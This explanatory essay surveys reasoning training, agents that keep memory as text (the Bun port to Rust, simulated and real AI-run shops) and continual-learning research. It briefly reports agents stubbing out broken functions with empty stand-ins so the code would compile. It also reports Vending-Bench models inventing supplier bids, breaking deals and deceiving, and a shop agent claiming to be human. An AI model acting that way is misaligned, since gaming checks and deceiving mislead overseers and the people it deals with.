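In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel observes that training a model on checkable mathematics and coding problems seems a simple idea, yet o1 came two years after GPT-4. By the release dates in Epoch's data, the gap was 18 months to o1-preview and 21 to the full o1. Patel acknowledges that the work involved a great deal of engineering and many discarded ideas, and he argues that a method that is easy to describe can take years to get working. He is therefore pessimistic about harder problems, such as operating a computer through its screen, which he expects to take longer than they seem to need.

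The gap includes at least two delays, though. Researchers had to find a recipe that worked, and they needed a model strong enough to produce some successful attempts. Patel measures the gap from GPT-4, which assumes that GPT-4 was strong enough. If it was only barely strong enough, researchers spent part of the delay waiting for better models.

Scott Alexander's judgement that the bend of 2024 was too small to be a new paradigm depends on measuring it against the twelve orders of magnitude in effective compute that Cotra's forecast had to cross. The tenfold efficiency gain that Ho's survey attributes to early reasoning models is one of those twelve, or about a year of ordinary progress at the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that Alexander quotes. A forecaster can ignore a year over three decades but not over five years.

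Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions what people mean when they say that advanced AI needs a breakthrough. He thinks fully automating AI research would probably require qualitatively new components. But these might be no more of a breakthrough than putting a language model in a loop that lets it take actions, and they could come quickly if AI had already sped up research. Reasoning training partly fits this description, since it combined a decades-old technique with an existing model. But Patel's example shows that an advance built from known parts can still take a long time to arrive.

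### More computation per answer

Reasoning models generate much more text than their predecessors. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another 10 to 20 times as many with extended reasoning on. The measured efficiency gain grows with the output length a user allows, so it can't be summarized in a single number.

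Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to separate the effects of better reasoning and longer reasoning. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* compares the two Claude models on hard mathematics problems. At the same answer length, training added 6 percentage points. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. On two other benchmarks, Ord (2025) attributes 63% and 92% of the gain to longer reasoning.

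This matters because a developer pays for training once, but pays for inference, the computation used to run the model, with every answer. Ord says that the training made longer reasoning productive. Without the training, most of the extra tokens would have been wasted. The two contributions are therefore hardly separate, and the split doesn't mean that buyers of the older model could have got 82% of the benefit by letting it run longer.

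Instead of reasoning at length, a model can use brute force, producing many short answers and using some rule to pick one. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop. But OpenAI's published charts don't show how much better.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes that longer outputs make AI steadily less economical. It counts a gain as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises as a share of what a human would charge for the same task. A model that takes on a ten-hour job instead of a one-hour job will write more, but a person would also charge more. In January 2026, Wiblin suggested that more than half of the gains in 2025 came from additional computation per answer, but by July he had partly withdrawn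 the claim for this reason.

### Ord's estimate of how far the training can scale

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. They plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for the compute used per answer and the other for the compute used in reinforcement learning. Multiplying the compute per answer by 100 raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each factor of ten. Multiplying the reinforcement-learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%, which Ord treats as half the slope. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% through training would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times.

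The estimate depends on how one reads the charts. The rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per factor of ten, which gives an estimate of about 4,300 instead of 10,000. Ord's best support is a later OpenAI chart, on which accuracy rose from 26% to 88% as the training of o1 and o3 increased over four factors of ten. He also finds that GPT-5 matched o3 with a third of the tokens, as he would expect after a tenfold increase in training. But this is a weak check, because OpenAI has not published how much training GPT-5 received.

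These poor returns mattered little at first because reinforcement learning started from almost no compute. If it grows from 1% to 10% of the compute used for initial training, total compute rises only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the initial amount. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the initial amount. Ord cites an xAI chart suggesting that Grok 4 had reached equality in July 2025. Epoch AI is less sure and estimates that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used between 10% and 100% as much compute as its initial training. Ord expected a further 10- to 100-fold increase to bring one or two more jumps in performance, with no easy gains after that. He calculates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

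Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reasoning training come largely with longer outputs, but doubts Ord's estimate that it takes 10,000 times the training to match 100 times the inference. That estimate rests on a few points read off charts without absolute numbers, and better algorithms can change how steeply performance rises with training compute. In one study, a newer procedure had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used for R1, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. If the slope doubled at large scale too, 100 times the training would match 100 times the inference, and the extra training in Ord's estimate would no longer be needed. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the slope has doubled at that scale.

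Epoch also argues that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Reaching 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, or fivefold a year. At Epoch's estimated rate, a task that costs $50,000 could cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice, so the real decline may be slower.

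By mid-2026, the slowdown that Ord predicted had not appeared in Epoch's index. The highest score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, almost 15 points a year. This doesn't refute him, because Fable 5 grew out of Mythos, which Wiblin describes as a much larger model that Anthropic probably trained from scratch. Its initial training may have supplied gains that reinforcement learning no longer could.

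### Would progress have waited?

Without reasoning training, scaling would probably have slowed but not stopped. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model without it, set a record among non-reasoning models with a score of 137.6. Extending the non-reasoning trend from that score gives two rough estimates of the delay, one using the trend's average rate of 6 points a year and the other using its last year's rate of 11 points.

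| Level on Epoch's index | Actual date | At 6 points a year | At 11 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150.0 (GPT-5) | August 2025 | March 2027 | April 2026 |
| 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | June 2026 | April 2029 | June 2027 |

The delay in reaching Fable 5's level is between one and almost three years. Developers would also have spent the money on something else, which might have shortened the delay.

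More compute for the older method would not have produced all the gains from reasoning training. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning let models complete tasks they had failed no matter how much computation they used per answer, including many of METR's tasks. So at practical scale, reasoning training was a higher-level innovation.

A delay in training models to reason at length would very likely have delayed milestones such as completing programming tasks that take a person several hours. Whether it would also have delayed a system that can do a remote worker's whole job depends on which remaining ingredient takes longest to develop, which may be memory.

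### The bearing on memory

Reasoning training is some evidence that a memory method could look unremarkable at first and then improve fast. Early versions of reasoning training used so little compute that developers could multiply it many times at small cost. If a memory method also used little compute at first, developers would have the same room to scale it up.

Reasoning had an advantage that memory lacks, because software can check a mathematics answer as soon as the model gives it, and a model can make thousands of attempts in a day. The value of remembering something may show only weeks later, when a new task requires it, and by then many other things have affected the result. The 18 months after GPT-4 are also a poor guide to waiting times in general, because they come from one method, chosen as an example because it worked.

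So far, better reasoning has not brought much learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) presented EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. Epoch saw little evidence that they improved with practice. Agents nevertheless became far more useful for programming from late 2025, and Wiblin knows of no progress on continual learning that could explain it. Agents apparently did not need such progress to handle projects of some hours, but projects that short do not require months of memory.

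## Agents that keep their memory as text

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a file system and a command line. Agents can work on a project for days and produce far more text than a context window holds. The model's weights stay fixed, so the system has to save as text anything the model will need later. In 2026, agents working this way produced software that would have taken people months or years to write, but agents that run shops the same way have done much worse.

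### Getting past the context window

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its billing program. The job will generate five million tokens of code, test results and reasoning, but the model's context window holds only one million. Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold, controls what enters the window.

The agent starts by reading the code and writing notes to a file, including the goal, a plan and the facts that seem important. Information can get lost even at this stage. If the manager mentions in passing that one customer's invoices need unusual rounding, and the agent doesn't write it down, the agent can use that fact only while the conversation stays in its context window.

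Days later, before changing the rounding code, the agent searches its notes. This step, called retrieval, fails if the agent searches for the wrong word or doesn't search at all, so developers often keep a short list of important notes permanently in the context window, with pointers to longer documents.

In compaction, the model writes a summary when the window is almost full, and the scaffold opens a new window with the summary in place of the full record. Replacing 900,000 tokens with 9,000 discards 99% of the text. The billing job would need five such summaries, each based partly on the one before. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each summary has a 59% chance of surviving all five. Notes in files don't lose detail this way, because the agent can reread the original wording.

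In his 2025 essay, Patel wrote that he and the coding agent Claude Code would work out a difficult optimisation, and the agent would often undo it after compaction had reduced their conversation to a summary. The optimised code was still there, but the summary had left out the reason for it.

The agent can also delegate parts of the job to other copies of the model. Each copy starts with an empty context window and sees only its instructions and the files it opens. The instructions may not mention the customer with the unusual rounding, and the copy may leave a problem it noticed out of its report.

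Models now find passages in their context window quite reliably. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's retrieval test at 512,000 to a million tokens. The greater risk is that the necessary text never gets into the window.

### The argument that better notes are enough

Supporters of "prosaic continual learning" argue that agents can learn on the job without any theoretical breakthrough. After each task, the model would write a few short memories that stay in its context window and detailed documentation that it can look up later. Better models would write and use both more skilfully.

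A rough calculation shows how long the space would last. If a task needs half of a million-token window, 500,000 tokens are free for memories. An agent that does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens from each fills this space in

500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

If an agent keeps only 100 tokens per task, the space for its notes lasts 500 days. Developers release new models every few months, and each new model could take over the old one's notes, shorten them and continue. The notes supply information about one workplace, and general ability improves with each new model.

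Writing good notes is difficult because the model has to distinguish information from the current job from what is already in its weights, then predict what a fresh copy of itself will need. Early memory features in ChatGPT stored many irrelevant facts. Models also had to learn when to ignore a note. In one user's comparison, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples, while Kimi K2.5 kept bringing it up. This is weak evidence that newer models use notes better, because it rests on one user's impressions of two models.

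Developers could train this skill directly with reinforcement learning. In one proposal, a model finishes a task and writes notes, and new copies then attempt further tasks with those notes. The reward is

reward = combined score of all the copies − penalty for the length of the notes

Most of the later tasks would resemble the first one, so that useful lessons raise the score. About a tenth would be unrelated, which would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. The proposal is an untested sketch and doesn't solve the problem of delayed feedback.

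### Greenblatt's very large software tasks

The strongest evidence for text memory comes from programming tasks whose results software can easily check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt describes two software projects that he estimates would take people 3 to 30 years. Agents using publicly available models and a scaffold he wrote completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work.

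He spent one to two hours writing guidance on goals, measures of progress and tools, much of which he could reuse. He had to remind the agents of their priorities, push them to continue when they stopped early, and ask them to clean up the code. One result matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. Both programs had low-quality code.

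Greenblatt doesn't identify the projects, so outsiders can't check his estimates. Depending on which ends of his ranges apply, the agents did between 1% and a third of the work. That is still far more than fits in one context window, and he had not expected it so soon. The results were one reason he roughly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%.

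He estimates that as of March 2026, the 50% time horizon for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter.

Easy checking helps twice. Developers can train models on such tasks, and an agent can test its own work as it goes along. A simplified calculation shows how much the second effect can matter. If an agent has a chance p of making a fatal mistake at each step, the number of steps it completes half the time is about

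n = 0.69 ÷ p

With one fatal mistake per thousand steps on average, n is about 690. If tests catch 99% of these mistakes and the agent repairs them, n rises to about 69,000. Tests also make up for gaps in memory. If an agent forgets the reason for an earlier decision and reverses it, a failing test reveals the error. In Patel's example, a speed test would have revealed it.

Greenblatt found that agents made much less progress on tasks where testing and repeated fixes helped less. On a hard AI research task, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them. He considers poor judgement the biggest obstacle in his attempts to automate safety research, and better notes would not necessarily remove it.

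### Porting Bun in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes another very large project. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its users download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and memory errors kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, rejects many such errors before the program runs, so Sumner used agents to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs him.

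He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which was 600 lines long according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Other copies of Claude then worked out from the code how long the program needs each piece of memory, and recorded the results in a table. All later copies used the guide and the table as shared memory.

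After a trial on three files, Sumner started on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the new code, so that the writer's justifications could not influence them. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once.

None of the new code worked at first. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through that list. Once the code compiled, they worked through the failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. By the end, the code passed every test on every platform, including 60,624 tests on Linux. A new copy of an agent could tell from the files and the latest errors what remained to be done, so it didn't need the project's history.

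The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, according to Bun. The models wrote 690 million tokens and read more than a hundred times as many, mostly text that the system had already processed and stored. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Other people can at least inspect the result. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

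Sumner supervised the agents for most of the 11 days. Two minutes into the full run, they began using commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished changes, so he banned those commands. Later, when he wanted all the code to compile, the agents replaced broken functions with empty stand-ins. He added a rule that reviewers must reject long explanations for workarounds, and the problem stopped a few hours later.

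At least one fact got lost despite all this. An agent gave a storage setting a temporary value of 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right one, but no later phase did. The low value cut the number of file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the limit. The port introduced 19 known errors, including this one, and the team has since fixed them all. The agent had written the note in the right place, but nothing in the process ensured that another agent would act on it.

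### Why porting suits agents

Anthropic (2026) lists several reasons why such ports suit agents. The work splits into many independent pieces, the old program specifies what the new one should do, and tests check whether it does. Failed tests also provide the next tasks. Gergely adds that the project needed a motivated engineer who knew the code thoroughly, extremely good tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well the result would work.

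Not all the conditions have to be in place at the start. Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, ported a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had no complete set of tests that worked for both languages, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through the old and new versions and compared the results. He ran the whole port three times, discarding the first two versions and improving the instructions after each. The comparison still required an old program, which a new product would not have.

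These ports also include a modest form of learning on the job. Anthropic recommends that when reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the developer add a sentence to the shared rulebook and have agents redo the affected files. Every later copy can then use the lesson without any change to its weights. But a person often had to notice the pattern, and the lessons were short and explicit. Tacit knowledge would be harder to pass on this way.

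### Simulated businesses

Running a business tests memory differently because the work never ends and no set of tests shows whether a given order was sensible. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in practical settings, developed Vending-Bench to test agents on this kind of work. According to the benchmark directory Steel.dev, agents in the original test misread delivery schedules and forgot orders even though they had unlimited external memory.

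Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the newer version, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The record of that year is many millions of tokens long. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

Scores have risen but remain far below this estimate. In February 2026, Futurism reported the results for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which started with $500. Vending Times reported the result for Claude Opus 5 in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

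| Model | Setting | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Alone | Just under $5,500 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Alone | Just over $8,000 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Competing with two other models | $11,182 | 18% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable to the others, because competition changes what an agent can earn. It is also hard to say how much of the remaining gap is due to memory. When Andon Labs published the estimate, it said that models were getting better at staying coherent over long periods but still lacked some of the analytical skills needed for a high score.

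A higher Vending-Bench balance is weak evidence of better memory, because scores also depend on how ruthless a model is. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models, and that the company found none of the deception it had seen in them. A post collected by Backlist names poor resistance to adversarial agents as another cause. Opus 5 then set a record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

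### Real shops

Agents have done worse at running real businesses. In 2025, an agent that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office lost money, gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). A second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the model, instructions, tools and division of roles all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded a similar agent to give away its whole stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

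Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 for seven of these machines, about $2,000 each. In 2026, the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco that rented for $7,500 a month. Luna chose the products, set the prices and hired two people. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits.

SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna scheduled nobody for the opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna repeatedly ordered too many candles and told callers it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop doesn't sell tea. A reliable check of earlier orders would have prevented the candle and tea mistakes.

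By spring, the shop had lost about $13,000 and needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, half of it for rent, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. In September, the news site SFGate found no customers there and said the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a more favourable account of an AI-run café in Stockholm, but after only two weeks.

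The shop shows that an agent with access to its records can still make elementary mistakes when no automatic check catches them. It doesn't show that text memory can't work, because a shop can fail when people don't want what it sells, however good its manager's memory is. The founders also never expected this one to make much money, and Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than the one Sumner used.

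### Is it memory or divisible work?

The ports may have succeeded because each worker needed so little context. Bun's files averaged 370 lines. A copy needed one of them, the guide, and parts of the table. Let s be the shared background that every worker needs, and p the material for its own part, both in tokens. Delegation works if

s + p ≤ the length of context the model can use well

In a port, s stays almost constant, so a project ten times as large needs ten times as many copies but hardly any more memory per copy. For a manager, s can grow every day because any earlier promise, complaint or failed experiment may affect the next decision. So far, agents have succeeded mainly on tasks where s is small.

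Parts of the Bun port were harder to divide. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 components, but many pieces of code depended on one another in circles. The agents had to classify where each piece should go and write down the result before they could divide the remaining work. Text memory can therefore support some decisions about a whole system, at least when the system already exists for agents to study. Greenblatt expects more difficulty with software that is hard to build in small steps, such as programs that run on many machines at once or depend on complicated algorithms.

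Large organisations also divide work, relying on written procedures and specialists who each see only a small part of the whole. Agents that can only handle work that divides into parts could therefore still do a large share of what companies pay for. But somebody has to divide the work and notice when the plan no longer fits. In the Bun port, Sumner did much of this himself.

Several jobs would test the objection properly. An agent could maintain a program for a year while customers keep changing their requirements, with the most important tests hidden until the end. It could look after the same 50 clients for six months, or run a research project in which each experiment takes weeks and the choice of the next one depends on earlier failures. In all these jobs, the reasons for old decisions still matter, and the agent can't recover them from the latest version of the files.

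A fair test also needs two comparisons. The first is between an experienced employee and an equally able newcomer. If the experienced employee doesn't do clearly better, the job doesn't reward experience. For the second, after six months, the testers could give the next month's work to two copies of the same model, one with the accumulated notes and one without. If the copy with the notes outperformed the other by as much as the experienced employee outperforms the newcomer, text memory would be enough for that job.

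## Models that keep learning in their weights

An agent that takes good notes can keep a full record of its first year, but the model that reads them still has the same weights as on the first day. The alternative is to keep training the model after deployment, so that experience changes its weights. Researchers have done this in small models with several methods, and have mostly worked on adding new knowledge without damaging existing knowledge.

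### What it could add, and why it is hard

Notes work well for facts and explicit rules. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) concede that a search tool can already supply the kind of facts they taught their model. But they doubt that looking things up would make an agent better at programming or reasoning, where the useful lesson is rarely a searchable passage. Training could build such skills directly into the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from around the start of 2026, conjectures that a model learning from its context window probably only recombines concepts it already has, while changes to its weights could form new ones.

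The main obstacle is that every weight contributes to many abilities, so a change that reduces the error on today's work also alters the model's answers on everything else. During the original training, developers avoid this by mixing all subjects together, but experience arrives one subject at a time. The resulting loss of old abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, notes that researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Developers can mix old material into each update, but the amount they have to repeat grows with the model's experience.

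Feedback is also scarce. Users rarely say whether an answer was right, and a single conversation provides only a little data on a narrow subject. If a model learned from every reaction, hostile users could teach it to misbehave.

Storing separate weights for each user takes a lot of memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, so a rack of NVIDIA chips with 13.4 TB of fast memory could hold only 95 personal copies. Personal copies also slow generation, because the chips have to read a different set of weights for each user, whereas they can read a shared copy once and use it to generate a token for every user in a batch.

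Finally, each update produces a model that nobody has tested. If a thousand companies each had a copy that changed weekly, the developer would have 52,000 new models a year to check. The overhang essay describes how a safety measure could fail without an attack. A model that reliably refuses a request may learn to classify it differently and stop refusing.

### Repeated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. To keep a model up to date, a developer can repeat it with recent work:

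new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error on recent examples

The gradient gives the effect of each weight on the error, and η sets the size of the step. A cheaper version, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

matrix in use = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With 32 columns in B and 32 rows in A, the addition has 262,144 weights, 1.6% as many, so a company can store a separate addition for each customer. Google already lets customers tune its Gemini models this way. According to Transformer, such additions work for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

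Lin and colleagues measured how much a model forgets with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. They turned 1,000 quiz questions into statements and taught them, one at a time, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. They then tested it on a different set of questions, NaturalQuestions. Its F1 score, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. However, the model was weak to begin with, scoring only 0.14 out of 1 at learning rates so low that training changed almost nothing.

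Self-distillation is a gentler form of fine-tuning. The old version of the model answers with a worked example in its context window, and the new version learns to give similar answers without the example. This moves what the model picked up from the example into its weights. Because the training targets come from the model itself, they stay close to what it already does, which limits the damage to its existing abilities.

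### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues' own method confines each update to a small part of the model. They replaced one layer with a memory table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. The layer works much like attention, except that the keys and values are weights. For every token, each of four heads finds the 32 slots that match best, and the layer mixes their values.

Training every slot that a new fact touches still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore ranks the slots by how specific they are to the new material:

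score = share of this batch's lookups × log((B + 1) ÷ (b + 1))

B is a number of batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is how many of them used the slot. A slot with 1% of the lookups scores 0.069 if no ordinary batch used it and zero if all of them did. The update then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores:

new value of a slot = old value − η × gradient

Each step changes 500 values of 1,024 numbers each, about 0.05% of the table, and everything else stays fixed. With this method, the NaturalQuestions score fell by only 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other methods. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia, and up to 10,000 slots could change at each step. It matched the other methods on questions about the passages and forgot much less.

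The comparison somewhat overstates the memory table's advantage. Lin and colleagues used the optimizer that worked best for each method, which was plain gradient descent for the memory table and AdamW for the others. When LoRA also used plain gradient descent, its best run reached an F1 of 0.58 on the new facts, against more than 0.7 for the memory table. But its NaturalQuestions score fell only from 0.14 to 0.09, a drop of about 36% instead of the 71% with AdamW. The memory table still forgot less when all the methods used AdamW.

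A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to models that had already finished their original training, so a developer would not have to train a new model from scratch. It again found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged the model's performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both studies taught the model facts, so neither shows that a few hundred slots can hold a skill, which may depend on weights throughout the model.

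### Learning while reading

A third group of methods changes weights as the model processes its input. In test-time training, the model divides a long text into chunks and trains on each one after reading it:

weights after a chunk = weights before it − η × gradient of the prediction error on the chunk

The text itself supplies the feedback, since the model only has to predict the next token. But ordinary training prepares a model to predict well with fixed weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) therefore includes the updates in the original training. The model first updates itself on each training text as it would in use, and the developer's software then adjusts the starting weights to reduce the error that remains. However, *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that full gradients through every adapted layer require a lot of computation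 and prevent the chips from processing chunks in parallel.

Titans, a Google design from December 2024, limits the changes to a small memory network M beside the main model. The network learns to return a value v when given a key k. Leaving out a term that smooths the steps, the rule is

new M = (1 − α) × old M − η × gradient of |M(k) − v|²

A surprising input produces a large gradient and so a large change, while α makes old content fade.

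Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, went further with a design called Hope. Its memory networks also generate their own targets and learning rates, which change with the input. A second part consists of blocks that update at different speeds. A fast block might change every few hundred tokens and a slow one every few thousand, each according to

weights after C tokens = weights before them − η × sum of the gradients over those tokens

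The fast blocks take in new material, and the slow ones preserve older knowledge that the fast ones may have lost.

To test these blocks, Behrouz and colleagues built them into Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and trained the models on 15 billion more tokens. The models learned to sort text into categories that arrived in stages, including 150 kinds of customer request. They were more accurate than ordinary Llama models that had received the same extra training and learned from examples in the context window. In another experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. The ordinary model did far worse after learning both in sequence than after learning each alone. The model with three added levels of memory learned both in sequence and almost matched the ordinary model's results for each language alone.

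Behrouz and colleagues also trained small models from scratch and tested whether they could find a detail in a long text. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy at 16,000 tokens.

| Detail to find | Transformer | Hope with attention | Hope without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 94.2 | 94.4 | 78.2 |
| A long random code | 40.8 | 42.4 | 24.8 |
| The right entry among several keys | 61.4 | 60.8 | 14.8 |

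Hope loses exact details without attention, as other designs with a fixed-size memory do, and is about level with the Transformer when it includes attention. BABILong tests reasoning over facts scattered through very long texts. Hope, which had trained on the test's tasks, stayed above 90% at 10 million tokens, while GPT-4, which had not, failed well before 256,000.

All these experiments test learning within one long input or a short series of lessons, and none follows a model through months of work. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the Hope team was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, whether his method might be enough for continual learning, he said he doubted it.

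### Eight methods on one model

Researchers usually test a new method on tasks they choose themselves, so results from different papers are hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) compares eight methods on the same tasks. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, with reasoning turned off.

| Approach | Methods | What changes |
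|---|---|---|
| Text | GEPA, ACE | A prompt that evolves by trial and error, or a playbook of advice |
| Fine-tuning | SFT, SDFT | All weights, by ordinary training or by self-distillation |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All weights, according to the scores of the model's own attempts |
| Compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A trained key-value cache, or weights that reset after each input |

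For each earlier task, they compared the model's accuracy at the end with its accuracy just after learning that task:

change = final accuracy − accuracy right after that stage

A negative average means forgetting.

The first setting had three unrelated stages: using software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and biology. Each had 500 training examples. GEPA improved quickly on finance, by almost 40%, but the gain nearly vanished after the biology stage. ACE's gain also faded. Self-distillation (SDFT) was the only method to finish all three tasks at or above the untrained model's level. This is the clearest case for changing weights, but GEPA had to put everything it learned into a single prompt. An agent with separate notes for each task could have kept the old finance instructions. Answers in the wrong format also scored zero, so the model may have forgotten formats rather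 than knowledge in some of the measured cases.

In the second setting, the model had to learn facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 and leave other facts alone. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24 in the last round, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from 0.30 to 0.15. Of the methods that changed the weights, only GRPO improved on the changed facts without a matching loss on the unchanged ones.

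Harrington and colleagues repeated this test with cleaner data, because many of the Wikipedia changes had only been reformatting and the scoring had given no credit for partly correct answers. Most of the damage disappeared. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or self-distillation no longer lost the old facts, but they didn't learn the new ones either. Models trained with GRPO or SDPO scored about 0.22 on the new facts, a small gain over the untrained model's 0.17. The comparison didn't include a search tool, which is the usual way to give an assistant recent facts.

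In the third setting, the model predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after the company filed its annual report. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in order. Text methods and GRPO got worse at predicting later years, apparently because they picked up patterns that did not last. Self-distillation's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but this result is suggestive at best. By the end, 2020 was the only future year left, and with 50 test reports the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

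In the fourth setting, agents carried out chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On chains of three steps, ACE's playbook raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised that of the 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40%. Because the models differ, these results don't establish which approach is better, but the playbook required far less experience. It drew on about 25 to 30 chains, while the fine-tuned model needed more than 1,200 successful runs by a stronger model. On chains of ten steps, the fine-tuned model succeeded 6.7% of the time.

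Text was therefore enough for practical advice about a familiar program, and it worked at least as well as changing the weights for adding new facts. Changing the weights helped most when the model had to learn several unrelated skills in turn. Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are insufficient in most settings, but after the rerun on cleaner data, the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. They also caution that larger models, or models that reason, could behave differently.

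### Notes against weights on the same puzzles

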